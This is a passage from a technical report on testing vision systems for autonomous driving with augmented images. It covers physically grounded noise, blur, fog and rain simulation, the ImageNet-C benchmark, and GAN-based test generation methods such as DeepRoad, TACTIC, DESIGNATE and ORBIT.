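| Transformation | New value | Physical cause | Measurement for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast and brightness | $aI+b$ | exposure, stray light | logged exposure times and brightness statistics |
| Gamma | $255\,(I/255)^{\gamma}$ | a different tone curve in the camera | the camera's permitted settings |
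| Hue | a shift around the colour circle | coloured lamps, wrong white balance | photographs of a grey card under lamps in the ODD |

Changing an object's colour can still make its category label wrong if the category depends on colour. Albumentations gives the example of a hue shift that turns a ripe red tomato green, which looks realistic but makes the ripeness label wrong. The same can happen to the label of a red traffic light.

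All these formulas act on the finished picture. The sensor's raw values are roughly proportional to the amount of light, but by this point the camera's image signal processor has converted them and applied a tone curve that brightens the dark areas. Yoshimura, Otsuka and colleagues (2022) argue in *Rawgment* that changing contrast, brightness or hue after this step produces pictures that a camera could not have taken at any light level.

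Suppose a camera's tone curve raises the amount of light, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the power 1/2.2, and a program subtracts 50 from every finished pixel to simulate poor light. A pixel of 60 drops to 10, which corresponds to a loss of 98% of the light, while a pixel of 200 drops to 150, a loss of 47%. No single change of exposure could produce both losses. Multiplying every pixel by one half does match a change of exposure, but it corresponds to 22% of the light, not 50%. A developer who measures what fraction of the light remains at dusk and multiplies the pixels by that fraction therefore makes the test picture too dark.

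One method is to apply the transformation to the raw image and then run the camera's processing on the result. This requires raw images, which most public driving datasets don't contain. Some programs approximate them by reversing the processing, but they can't recover detail where the finished image is pure white or pure black.

### Why a darkened day image is not a night image

Dividing every pixel value in a daytime image by ten darkens it, but the result differs from a real night image in both lighting and camera response. By day, the sky and sun light the whole street. At night, the light comes from headlights, street lamps and windows, so one pedestrian may stand in a bright patch while another, five metres away, is barely visible. The division preserves both pedestrians' daytime contrast with their surroundings and leaves the street lamps off. A real camera also compensates for darkness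 by lengthening the exposure, which adds motion blur, and raising the amplifier gain, which adds noise, so the final image may not be very dark.

A night simulation therefore needs the positions of the lamps, the distance to each surface and the way each surface reflects light. *Sun Off, Lights On* (Tzevelekakis, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) estimates all of this from a single daytime photograph. Trained models estimate the distance, orientation, colour and roughness of each visible surface, and another model marks the objects that could emit light at night, in 16 categories such as vehicle front lights. The program builds a three-dimensional scene, removes the sun and switches lamps on at random. Lamps in the same group, such as the two headlights of one car, can share settings. The program then traces rays of light through the scene to compute the night image.

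The team measured the lamps' colours by photographing a grey card under real lamps, but took each lamp's brightness from intervals it set empirically. This is a weak point for a pedestrian test, because lamp brightness largely determines who is visible. For materials, the method relies on a model trained on indoor scenes, because no outdoor dataset with labelled surface roughness existed. The assumption that this model also works outdoors is untested. A photograph also shows only the near side of things, so anything that casts light or shadow from outside the picture is missing. *NPSim* (2025), a thesis on the same kind of simulation, adds that it leaves out the motion blur from long exposures at night.

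### Noise

Noise is random variation in pixel values. Common augmentation programs offer three kinds. Gaussian noise adds a random number to each pixel, $I'=I+n$ with $n\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$, and models disturbances in the camera's electronics. Shot noise occurs because light arrives as separate photons. The number of photons a pixel receives follows a Poisson distribution with mean and variance $\bar u$. Impulse noise replaces a small share of the pixels with extreme values, as errors in transmitted bits can do.

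For a real sensor, Yoshimura and colleagues combine the electronic and photon effects. The raw value of a pixel varies around its mean $\mu$ with variance

$$\sigma^2=g\alpha\mu+g^2\sigma_d^2+\sigma_r^2.$$

Here $g$ is the gain, $\alpha$ describes how efficiently the sensor turns photons into signal, $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance of the electronic noise that arises before the amplifier, and $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance of the noise that arises after it.

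Anyone with the camera can measure these numbers by taking rapid series of raw pictures of a colour chart at several gains and exposures, then calculating the mean and variance of each pixel over time within each series. At any one gain, plotting the variance against the mean gives a straight line with slope $g\alpha$ and intercept $g^2\sigma_d^2+\sigma_r^2$. Comparing the lines for several gains separates the three unknowns. The noise setting can then be calculated from the gain that the camera uses in the condition under test.

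Base images already contain noise, so the program should add only what is missing. If the light changes by a factor $p_u$ and the gain by a factor $p_g$, the new raw value is

$$x'=p_up_g\,x+\mathcal N\!\left(0,\;p_u(1-p_u)p_g^2g\alpha\mu+(1-p_u^2)p_g^2g^2\sigma_d^2+(1-p_u^2p_g^2)\sigma_r^2\right).$$

A pixel with mean 400, $g=\alpha=1$ and no electronic noise has a variance of 400 and a standard deviation of 20. If only a quarter of the light arrives at dusk and the camera quadruples the gain, the pixel is as bright as before, but the formula adds a variance of 1,200, for a total of 1,600 and a standard deviation of 40. Adjusting brightness alone would not reproduce this doubling of the noise. The formula can't turn a dusk image into a daylight one, because a program can't subtract noise from a picture. Base images should therefore be brighter and cleaner than the condition they imitate.

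Adding Gaussian noise to the finished picture skips all of this. The tone curve from the earlier example stretches differences in dark areas and compresses them in bright ones, so electronic noise that is equally strong in the raw data becomes more than eight times stronger in the finished picture at 1% of full brightness than at 50%. Most colour sensors also record only one colour at each pixel and fill in the other two from its neighbours, which spreads noise at one pixel into a small coloured blotch. The camera may then smooth and compress the picture. Independent noise of equal strength at every finished pixel has none of these features, so it can affect a detector differently.

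Yoshimura and colleagues report that training with their method doubled recognition accuracy on test images that were very dark or had extreme contrast, about half of which had strong camera shake. The result concerns training and combines the effects of several changes, but it suggests that detectors are sensitive to such details.

The team had to process each dark test picture several times with different settings to make the people in it visible for annotation. Augmentation avoids this work because the altered images inherit the original labels, but those labels may include people whom nobody could find in the noise.

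### Blur

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours:

$$I'(u,v)=\sum_{i,j}k(i,j)\,I(u-i,v-j),\qquad\sum_{i,j}k(i,j)=1.$$

The set of weights $k$, called the kernel, determines the kind of blur. A disc-shaped kernel simulates poor focus, and one shaped like a short line simulates movement.

The diameter of the disc follows from the lens. For an object at distance $d$, a lens with focal length $F$ and f-number $N$, focused at distance $d_0$, produces a disc of diameter

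$$c=\frac{|d-d_0|\,F^2}{d\,(d_0-F)\,N}.$$

*Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (Tremblay, Halder et al., 2020) uses this formula to blur raindrops. If the pedestrian detector's camera focuses at 6 m with an f-number of 2, a point 1 m away blurs into a disc 3 pixels wide, and a point 50 m away into a disc half a pixel wide. A pedestrian in traffic is therefore practically sharp if the lens is correctly adjusted. Uniform defocus blur simulates a lens that heat or an impact has moved out of adjustment. The developer can find the range of blur to apply by photographing a test chart with cameras at the highest and lowest permitted temperatures.

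For movement, the length of the line is the distance that the image travels across the sensor during the exposure. When the camera turns at $\omega$ radians a second with an exposure of $T$ seconds, the length near the centre is about $f_{\mathrm{px}}\,\omega T$, where $f_{\mathrm{px}}$ is the focal length in pixels. At 20 degrees a second and an exposure of 10 milliseconds,

$$1200\times0.349\times0.010\approx4\text{ pixels}.$$

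At night, with a 30-millisecond exposure, the same turn blurs the image across more than 12 pixels. Logged turning rates and exposure times give the full range of blur lengths and how often each occurs.

When a car drives straight ahead, motion blur varies with an object's position. At speed $v$, an object at distance $Z$ and sideways offset $X$ moves across the image at $f_{\mathrm{px}}Xv/Z^2$ pixels per second. At 50 km/h with a 10 ms exposure, a pedestrian 3 m to the side leaves a smear of 5 pixels at a distance of 10 m, but only 0.2 pixels at 50 m. Applying a single line kernel to the whole image blurs both pedestrians equally, which makes the distant one harder to detect than it would be in a real image. Simulating this blur correctly requires the distance at every pixel.

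Blur makes the position of an object's edge uncertain by about the length of the smear. A four-pixel smear hardly affects a box 40 pixels wide, but for a distant pedestrian only 8 pixels wide, it could determine whether the detection reaches an IoU of 0.5.

Simulated blur also reduces noise. A program that averages four pixels halves the random noise in them, whereas in a real camera, turning the car faster adds blur without reducing the electronic noise. Yoshimura and colleagues therefore add the lost noise back after blurring. Without this correction, the test combines a difficult condition with unusually low sensor noise.

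### Fog

Fog has two effects on the light that reaches the camera. Water droplets scatter some of the light from an object away, and they scatter daylight from elsewhere into the line of sight. The standard formula is

$$I=J\,t+A\,(1-t),\qquad t=e^{-\beta d},$$

where $J$ is the pixel in clear air, $A$ is the airlight (the colour of the fog itself), $d$ is the distance to the object, and $t$ is the share of the object's light that arrives. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the density.

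Unlike most severity settings, $\beta$ converts directly into visibility, which weather stations record. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which $t$ falls to 0.05, so it equals $2.996/\beta$. If "dense fog" in the detector's ODD means a visibility of 100 m, $\beta$ is about 0.03 per metre. At 50 m, $t$ is then 0.22, and with an airlight of 200, the pixel value of a pedestrian's dark coat changes from 60 to $60\times0.22+200\times0.78\approx169$. If the wall right behind the pedestrian has a pixel value of 120 without fog, the difference between coat and wall shrinks from 60 to 13 at this distance, and would shrink to 3 at 100 m.

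In *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017) applied this formula to Cityscapes to create Foggy Cityscapes, which became a standard dataset. Each scene has five versions, with $\beta$ from 0.005 to 0.06, corresponding to visibilities of about 600, 300, 150, 100 and 50 m. All five keep the labels of the original clear image.

Most of the work went into estimating distances. Software can calculate depth from Cityscapes' pairs of pictures, taken by two cameras side by side, but the resulting maps contain errors and large holes. Sakaridis and colleagues first discarded depth values where the matching points in the two pictures had clearly different colours. They then divided the picture into about 2,000 small patches, each of similar colour throughout, assumed each was flat, and fitted a plane to every patch with enough valid depth values. They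 gave each remaining patch the plane of a nearby patch of similar colour. A final filter aligned the fog with the edges in the photograph.

Errors in depth cause errors in contrast. If the depth map puts the pedestrian at 40 m instead of 50 m, the contrast in dense fog is 35% too high. Errors at the outline are more visible, because a rim of thin fog around a person can give the detector an edge that real fog would hide. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) describes another defect of Foggy Cityscapes, in which colour patterns on a surface show up as patterns in the fog. It reduces this by using the labelled outlines of objects to correct the depth maps. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) avoids the problem by adding fog to computer-generated streets, where the exact distances are available. Its fog looks more realistic,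 but the streets are no longer photographs.

Even with perfect distances, hard shadows in sunny base images remain a problem for simulated fog, and most Cityscapes scenes are sunny. Sakaridis and colleagues kept only overcast scenes in which the program had taken the airlight from a sky pixel, which left 550 of the 3,475 finely annotated images. A tester who filters base images this way should expect to lose many of them, and the rest may be unrepresentative in other respects, such as season.

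The formula assumes that fog density and airlight are the same everywhere. Real fog comes in banks, and assuming constant airlight is generally valid only by day. The published description of *A-BDD* lists other details that Foggy Cityscapes lacks: an overcast effect, blur that varies over the scene and halos around lamps.

The formula adds amounts of light, but the 60 and 200 in the example are finished pixel values. If the program first reverses the tone curve (again with the power 2.2), mixes the light and then reapplies the curve, the coat comes out at 180 instead of 169. The wall becomes 186, so the two differ by 6 instead of 13. The visibility is 100 m in both cases, but the pedestrian has more than twice as much contrast when the program mixes the pixel values directly. A measured $\beta$ is therefore not enough to make the fog physically correct, and a test report should state at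 which stage the program applied the fog.

### Rain

Rain is harder to simulate than fog because individual drops are large enough to see. *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019) gives drop diameters of 0.1 to 10 mm and falling speeds of up to 10 m/s. Stating rainfall in millimetres an hour, as meteorologists do, is less ambiguous than using a label such as "heavy". The 2019 paper calls anything above 50 mm an hour heavy, whereas Tremblay and colleagues describe 100 mm an hour as a typical autumn shower.

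Tremblay and colleagues treat distant and near drops separately. Distant ones blend into a veil, which follows the fog formula with

$$t=e^{-0.312\,R^{0.67}d},$$

where $R$ is the rainfall in millimetres an hour and $d$ is in kilometres. At 50 mm an hour, this corresponds to a visibility of about 700 m, and at 200 mm an hour, to about 280 m. So even an extreme cloudburst veils a pedestrian less than the dense fog in the earlier example.

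The program draws the near drops as streaks. A particle simulator calculates where each drop larger than 1 mm is at the start and end of the exposure, given the rainfall, the camera and the speed of the car. For each drop, the program selects a suitable streak from a library of 20, each with ten patterns of wobble, and bends it into position. To set the streak's brightness, it has to estimate the light from outside the picture, because a drop acts as a tiny wide-angle lens that gathers light from 165 degrees, much more than the camera sees. It then blurs the streak for focus and blends it into the picture according to how long the drop covered each pixel. Finally, it restores the average brightness of the picture, as a camera's automatic exposure would.

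The same rain leaves longer streaks in an image when the camera's exposure is longer. A drop falling at 10 m/s moves 5 cm during a 5-millisecond exposure, which makes a streak of 30 pixels at a distance of 2 m for the detector's camera. With a 2-millisecond exposure, the streak is 12 pixels long. Streaks copied from another project's pictures therefore reflect that project's exposure time. The method needs the exposure time, the camera's calibration, the car's speed and a depth map. Tremblay and colleagues had to assume some of these for existing collections.

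In a study with 67 people, the simulated rain received an average realism score of 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.08 to 0.30 for earlier methods and 0.77 for real photographs. It includes only the falling water and omits other effects of rain, such as wet surfaces, reflections and a grey sky.

Those omissions may be more important than the streaks. Tremblay and colleagues found that real rainy pictures from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, showed dark scenes with heavy cloud and blurred drops on the lens, but no visible falling rain. According to their table of results, a detector was less than half as accurate on these pictures as on clear-weather ones, though the paper's text gives different scores, with a fall of almost exactly half. Simulated rain of 200 mm an hour on another dataset reduced the accuracy of six detectors by 12% to 30%. The datasets and training differ,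 so the two results aren't directly comparable, but testers shouldn't treat streaks alone as a test of rain.

### Lens drops, wet roads and glare

Simulating a drop on the windscreen requires the blur formula but no depth map of the street, because the drop is nearer to the camera than everything else in the scene. At 5 cm from the detector's camera, its blur disc is about 70 pixels wide. The drop therefore appears as a soft patch that can cover a whole pedestrian, whereas simple programs draw a crisp bead. The light inside the patch comes from a wide part of the scene, including areas outside the picture that the program has to invent. To set the number and size of the drops, a developer can spray water on a real windscreen and photograph it at intervals with the wipers running.

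For a wet road, a program blends each road pixel with a mirrored part of the scene:

$$I'=(1-r)\,I+r\,I_{\mathrm{mirror}}.$$

On flat ground, a pedestrian's reflection is upside down, starts at the feet and is as tall as the pedestrian. At 20 m, it extends 102 pixels down the picture. The program needs the distance of every object to find where each reflection begins, and a segmentation map to keep the reflections on the road. The share $r$ depends on the amount of water and the roughness of the asphalt, and it increases as the line of sight becomes flatter. A developer could measure $r$ by photographing a lamp and its reflection on a wetted test track. *A-BDD* has settings for the strength of the reflections and the roughness of the ground, and draws puddles with random outlines.

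A mirrored photograph only approximates a reflection in water. A real reflection shows the scene from below, including the underside of a car, which is missing from the base image. The formula also omits the spray behind other vehicles. The pedestrian's label must stay the same and exclude the reflection. If the detector marks the reflection as another person, that is a false positive.

Glare adds light to the image and can be modelled as $I'=I+G$, where $G$ is strongest at the sun or lamp and fades with distance from it. It comes from light that scatters in the lens or on a dirty windscreen. As with fog, the sum is correct only for linear light values, before the camera applies its tone curve. A developer can calculate how often the sun is in front of the camera from the date, time, place and heading of the car. Measuring the amount of scattering requires pictures of a bright lamp taken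 through clean and dirty glass.

Simulating sun in front of the camera requires more than adding a bright spot to the sky. Objects seen against the sun look dark, as Jöckel and Seifert point out for traffic signs, and the camera shortens its exposure, which darkens the rest of the picture too. Shadows should also fall towards the camera. *A-BDD* therefore uses depth and segmentation maps to shade objects and cast new shadows on the road. An overcast base image avoids the second set of shadows that appears if the original already has sunlight from another direction, such as the left.

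### The fifteen common corruptions

Many robustness tests apply a set of transformations to existing pictures. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applied 15 transformations, each at five levels of severity, to the validation pictures of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The result, called ImageNet-C, contains 75 versions of each picture.

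| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Developers could download the images and compare classifiers on the same set, which had been difficult when every team made its own distortions. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on these corruptions and provided four others (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for experiments during development. Spatter imitates rain or mud on a lens.

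To score a classifier on corruption $c$, they add up its error rates $E_{s,c}$ over the five severities and divide by the corresponding sum for AlexNet, an older network:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 corruptions. ResNet-50, a widely used network, scored 76.7%, which means that its errors were on average about three-quarters of AlexNet's, not that it failed on 76.7% of the pictures. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the score. This is sensible for ranking classifiers, but the resulting score doesn't give the failure rate that a safety engineer is looking for.

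Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as average performance over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the real world. But their benchmark gives all 15 corruptions equal weight, so frost counts as much as brightness.

A second set, ImageNet-P, contains short sequences in which the picture changes slightly from frame to frame. It is used to measure how often the classifier's answer changes between frames. For ResNet-18, a smaller network, the answer changed in 15.6% of the steps when only the scale changed slightly. This test doesn't require assumptions about how strong a real disturbance would be, since a slight change of scale shouldn't turn one object into another. However, it doesn't detect when a model gives the same wrong answer in every frame.

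The severity levels in ImageNet-C are ranks that its designers chose, and they describe the range as "from negligible to pulverizing". A level 3 blur is stronger than a level 2 blur, but the levels don't correspond to a quantity that can be measured on a road. The same level can also be harder for one type of corruption than for another. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer image models, found that Gaussian noise clearly reduced the accuracy of one model, CLIP, from severity 3, while shot noise did so from severity 4. It left out severity 5 because the object was often no longer visible.

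The effect of a setting also depends on the size of the picture. According to Albumentations, averaging over 5 by 5 pixels is imperceptible in a picture 1,024 pixels wide but destroys the fine detail in one 64 pixels wide. An early version of the benchmark, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), reports that results on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels did not predict robustness on larger ones. A motion blur of 4 pixels has a physical meaning only for a given focal length, exposure time and turning rate.

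The benchmark's fog severities cannot be converted into physical visibilities. ImageNet has no depth maps, so the benchmark draws a random cloud pattern over the picture regardless of distance. Suppose a given severity reduces contrast to 40% of its original value everywhere. That corresponds to a visibility of 33 m for a pedestrian 10 m away, but 327 m for one 100 m away. Real fog of uniform density has only one visibility, so a pass at that severity cannot support a claim such as "the detector works down to a visibility of 100 m".

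## Changing images with generative adversarial networks

Snow affects each object in a street photograph differently. It hides the kerb, changes the texture of the road and settles on branches, so no short formula can describe it. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns such changes from example photographs. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced GANs in 2014, and by 2018 software engineers were using them to add rain and snow to clear-weather driving footage. The results can look more natural than drawn streaks, but unlike the fog formula, a GAN does not provide a strength setting with a physical meaning or guarantee that every pedestrian stays in the labelled position.

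### The generator and the discriminator

A GAN consists of two neural networks that a program trains together. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and returns a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the image is a real photograph. A single expression governs the training of both:

$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\ln D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z}[\ln(1-D(G(z)))],$$

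where $p$ is the distribution of real photographs. The program alternates between two steps. It adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise the value, which requires scores near 1 for photographs and near 0 for generated images. It then adjusts the generator's weights to lower the value, which requires images with higher scores. If the discriminator gives every photograph 0.9 and every generated image 0.1, the value is $2\ln 0.9\approx-0.21$. If it can't tell them apart and gives everything 0.5, the value is $2\ln 0.5\approx-1.39$.

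Suppose the generator's images have the distribution $q$. The best possible discriminator is then

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

and putting it into the expression gives $-\ln 4+2\,\mathrm{JS}(p,q)$. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only if they are identical. Ideal training therefore makes the generated images match the photographs as a collection, with the same kinds of image in the same proportions. The expression contains no term for whether any particular image is correct, and several of the failures described below follow from that.

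### Translation with and without paired images

To make a test image, the generator has to start from a base image instead of random numbers. This is called image-to-image translation. The simplest case is pix2pix, which learns from pairs of images that show the same scene in two forms, $a$ and $b$. Its discriminator sees the input together with the output, so it can penalise an output that looks real but doesn't fit the input. A second term compares the output with the correct answer pixel by pixel:

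$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GAN}}(G,D)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert b-G(a)\rVert_1.$$

The pixel term alone would produce blurry pictures, because a blurred mix of several plausible outputs has a low average error. The GAN term penalises the blur. A later version, pix2pixHD, produces larger pictures by using several discriminators, each working at a different image resolution.

To train pix2pix to add rain to images, a developer would need pairs of photographs showing the same street in dry and wet weather, with every car and pedestrian in the same position. Such pairs are rare. However, annotators of street scenes draw a segmentation map for each photograph, so a developer can use these pairs to train pix2pixHD to turn maps into photographs.

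CycleGAN needs only two separate piles of pictures, such as clear streets and rainy streets. It trains one generator $G$ from clear to rainy and another, $F$, from rainy to clear, each with its own discriminator. To tie the output to the input, it adds a cycle loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cyc}}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert F(G(x))-x\rVert_1+\mathbb{E}\,\lVert G(F(y))-y\rVert_1.$$

Here $x$ is a clear image and $y$ is a rainy one. If $G$ removes a pedestrian, $F$ should be unable to put the same pedestrian back, so the loss should rise.

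UNIT, another method for unpaired pictures, adds the assumption that a clear image and a rainy image of the same scene have the same internal description. For example, the clear-weather encoder $E_1$ compresses a clear photograph $x$ of a pedestrian at the kerb into an array of numbers, which ideally describes the road, the kerb and the pedestrian without the weather. The rain generator $G_2$ expands this array into the rainy version, $G_2(E_1(x))$. During training, the rain discriminator compares such pictures with real rainy ones. The program also encodes the rainy version, decodes it as clear weather and compares the result with the original photograph. A further loss trains the encoder and generator for each type of weather to reproduce images of that weather. After training, the program needs only $E_1$ and $G_2$ to make rainy test images.

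### Metamorphic testing and DeepRoad

Once the program has made a rainy image, the tester needs to know what the system should do with it. Metamorphic testing answers this for programs whose correct output is unknown, by checking a relation between two outputs. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 0.7 can still check that $\sin(-0.7)=-\sin(0.7)$. For a network that steers a car from camera images, the usual relation is that the steering angle should stay about the same when only the weather changes. With $\tau$ for the translation and $\epsilon$ for the tolerance in degrees, the system passes on image $x$ if

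$$|f(\tau(x))-f(x)|\le\epsilon.$$

*DeepTest* (2018) used this idea with hand-coded image changes such as blur, fog and rotation. It set the tolerance for steering deviations by multiplying the network's mean squared error on labelled images by an adjustable factor. It therefore allowed larger deviations for a network that steered badly in clear weather.

In *DeepRoad*, also from 2018, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues objected that such images look artificial. The fog in DeepTest resembles smoke laid over a dimmed picture, and the rain is a set of lines, so a tester can't tell whether an error comes from the network or from the test. *DeepRoad* replaced the hand-written changes with UNIT and tested three steering networks from a public competition run by the education company Udacity. The base images came from two highway recordings with 20,826 frames in total. The table shows for how many images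 the predicted angle changed by more than the tolerance.

| Weather | Network | More than 10° | More than 20° | More than 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 0 |

In snow, Chauffeur has more than seven times as many failures with a tolerance of 10 degrees as with a tolerance of 40. A safety team would have to derive the tolerance from how far the car may leave its path, which these counts don't show.

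Autumn's results in rain are strange because every image that changed its steering angle by more than 10 degrees changed it by more than 40. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does badly because, unlike Chauffeur, it doesn't use a recurrent network to draw on earlier frames. Another possible cause is that UNIT translates each frame separately, while Autumn first calculates optical flow, the apparent motion between frames. If the invented road texture flickers from one frame to the next, the optical flow will include motion that never happened. Real rain would not cause this error, and the counts can't distinguish between the two explanations.

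The relation can also mislead. Suppose the correct angle is 12 degrees to the left and the tolerance is 10 degrees. A network that predicts 0 degrees in sunshine and 1 degree in rain passes, although it is wrong both times. A network that predicts 0 in sunshine and 12 in rain fails, although its answer in rain is correct. The pedestrian detector's base images have labels, so the developer can score its output on the rainy images against those labels directly, without the relation. Metamorphic testing is more useful for recorded driving that nobody has annotated.

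DeepRoad also includes a check, for use on the road, to reject images unlike those the steering network was trained on. It passes each image through VGGNet, a standard image classifier, and takes two sets of values from inside the network, one describing the image's content and the other its texture. It reduces these to three numbers per image and measures the average distance to the 100 nearest training images. In a test on real images rather than GAN output, with a threshold of 2.5, the check rejected all of the rainy images, 85% of the snowy ones and 21% of the sunny ones.

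A car that rejected a fifth of its sunny images would be of little use. The comparison is also confounded, because the sunny images came from the same Udacity data as the training images, while the rain and snow images came from YouTube. Some of the measured distance may therefore reflect a different camera or region.

### TACTIC and the search for difficult weather

UNIT makes one rainy version of each picture. Rain varies, and a tester may want to know which kind of rain causes the most errors. Li, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Testing DNN-based Autonomous Driving Systems under Critical Environmental Conditions*, presented a system called TACTIC for this purpose. It uses MUNIT, a GAN that splits each image into two codes. The content code $c$ describes what both kinds of weather have in common, such as the shape of the road and the trees beside it. The style code $s$ describes what is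 specific to one kind, such as the light, the clouds and the amount of rain. To make a rainy image, MUNIT takes the content code of a clear photograph and combines it with a rain style:

$$x'=G_2(c,s).$$

The same style can be applied to a whole set of photographs, which then all show roughly the same weather. TACTIC searches for styles that cause steering errors. It starts with one style vector, changes it at random, translates the test images with the new style and runs the steering network on them. It keeps the new style if it scores higher than the old one. The score combines the number of steering errors with a measure of how varied the network's internal activity is. To measure this variety, TACTIC divides the range of values that each artificial neuron produced during training into sections and counts how many sections the test images reach. An alternative version counts values outside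 that range.

The variety measure is meant to stop the search from finding the same error repeatedly, but its effectiveness is doubtful. *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (Attaoui and Pastore, 2025) cites several studies in which measures based on neuron activity were of limited use for identifying inputs that cause failures.

A search that maximises errors also favours styles that damage the image. Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024), in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, applied TACTIC to 220 photographs from Cityscapes in five kinds of weather. They measured how well a segmentation network found the cars, using the IoU between the predicted and the labelled car pixels. In sunshine, at night and in snow at night, the images looked realistic and the median IoU was 80% to 90%. In rain and in daytime snow, the median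 was 10%, and no cars were visible in the images, although the labels still listed them. A tester who did not look at the images would have recorded a severe weakness in rain.

The size of this effect is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. The paper reports an IoU above 75% for three-quarters of all 1,100 TACTIC images. But in its breakdown by weather, no rainy image exceeds 32% and no daytime-snow image exceeds 36%. Those two groups contain 440 images, so at most three-fifths of the total could exceed 75%.

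### From simulated layouts to realistic streets

The same team's system DESIGNATE uses a GAN in a different role. It starts from a simulator, so in this report's terms its images are simulated rather than augmented. The simulator, AirSim, places a camera in a virtual town and produces a segmentation map of the view. The GAN, a pix2pixHD model trained on Cityscapes photographs and their segmentation maps, turns this map into a picture that resembles a European street. The map also serves as the label, so nobody has to annotate the picture.

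A genetic algorithm chooses the position and direction of the camera. It keeps a population of 12 settings over 100 generations, combining and altering the better ones to lower the IoU for cars and to produce images that differ from those already found. DESIGNATE measures this difference by comparing features from ResNet-50 instead of pixels, because a slight turn of the camera changes almost every pixel without changing the situation. The search discards views from off the road, views without cars, and views in which cars fill at least 40% of the image.

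Over ten repetitions, the search kept an average of 721 images. The network's median IoU on them was 0.77, compared with 0.85 for images from randomly chosen camera positions. On a quarter of the kept images, the network didn't detect a single car pixel. Some of these failures will be real weaknesses in the network, but others may occur because the GAN failed to draw the car. DESIGNATE therefore also discards an image if the network's IoU on the simulator image is more than 0.1 higher than on the GAN image. This rule removes images with missing cars, but it can also remove images in which the GAN drew the car correctly and the network failed to detect it.

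Attaoui and colleagues then retrained the network with up to 900 of DESIGNATE's images added to its 2,975 training photographs. On 500 real Cityscapes photographs, the median IoU rose from 0.82 to 0.90. Retraining on the original photographs alone gave 0.84, as did adding TACTIC's images. They take the improvement as evidence that DESIGNATE's images are realistic. However, plain simulator pictures found by the same search, without any GAN, also raised the median, to 0.86, so images can help in training without being realistic. The rise to 0.90 therefore doesn't establish that failures occur equally often on DESIGNATE's images and on real ones.

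A second study on pictures of Mars shows more clearly what the GAN contributes. The task was to mark soil, sand, bedrock and rocks for a rover, and the team had built its own, fairly crude simulator. The median score, measured as IoU averaged over all classes, was 0.32 when the search ran on plain simulator pictures and 0.49 when it ran with the GAN. Attaoui and colleagues conclude that many of the failures on plain pictures came from the crude graphics and would not occur on Mars.

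The GAN may also have made the task too easy. The median after translation was 0.64 on randomly chosen Mars views, compared with 0.44 on real test photographs, though the comparison isn't exact because the scenes differ. Pix2pixHD was trained on the same photographs as the network under test, which could make its pictures unusually similar to that network's training data.

### Tests without a label map

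Many simulators can't produce the label map that DESIGNATE needs. PANGU, for example, which the European Space Agency uses to render planets and asteroids, provides no segmentation labels. Attaoui and Pastore developed ORBIT, a successor to DESIGNATE, for such simulators. It uses CycleGAN to turn the simulator's image directly into a realistic one, and it guides the search without needing the correct answer.

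The study tried four substitutes for the correct answer. The first, a metamorphic relation, mirrors the picture, runs the network on both versions, and checks whether the second answer is the mirror image of the first. If it isn't, at least one answer is wrong. The second checks whether the answer changes after adding noise to the picture. The third compares activity inside the network with the activity on training images. The fourth, Monte Carlo dropout, switches off random parts of the network several times and measures how much the answers vary.

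To compare these fairly, Attaoui and Pastore first ran them with pix2pixHD on labeled Mars scenes. Lower values mean the search found harder images.

| What guided the search | Median IoU over all classes |
|---|---|
| Mirroring | 0.44 |
| Noise | 0.48 |
| Internal activity | 0.50 |
| True labels (DESIGNATE) | 0.50 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.63 |
| Nothing (random views) | 0.64 |

Mirroring did slightly better than the true labels, while dropout was hardly better than chance. The network first needed 20 more rounds of training to handle mirrored pictures. Otherwise the search would have found pictures that were difficult only because they were mirrored. Mirroring only finds errors that differ between a picture and its mirror image, so a network that misses a rock in both still gets a perfect score.

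Replacing pix2pixHD with CycleGAN brought back the problem of missing objects. The search might turn the rover until a small rock comes into view, and CycleGAN might then leave the rock out. Attaoui and Pastore report that both GANs led the search to the same kinds of scene, but they grouped the simulator's label maps rather than the finished pictures, so this result doesn't show whether CycleGAN drew the rocks. They advise engineers to label the resulting images by hand before using them for retraining, and to label a few from each group when looking for hazards. Labeling by hand costs less than collecting pictures in space, but it removes much of the saving from using generated images.

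### How objects appear and disappear

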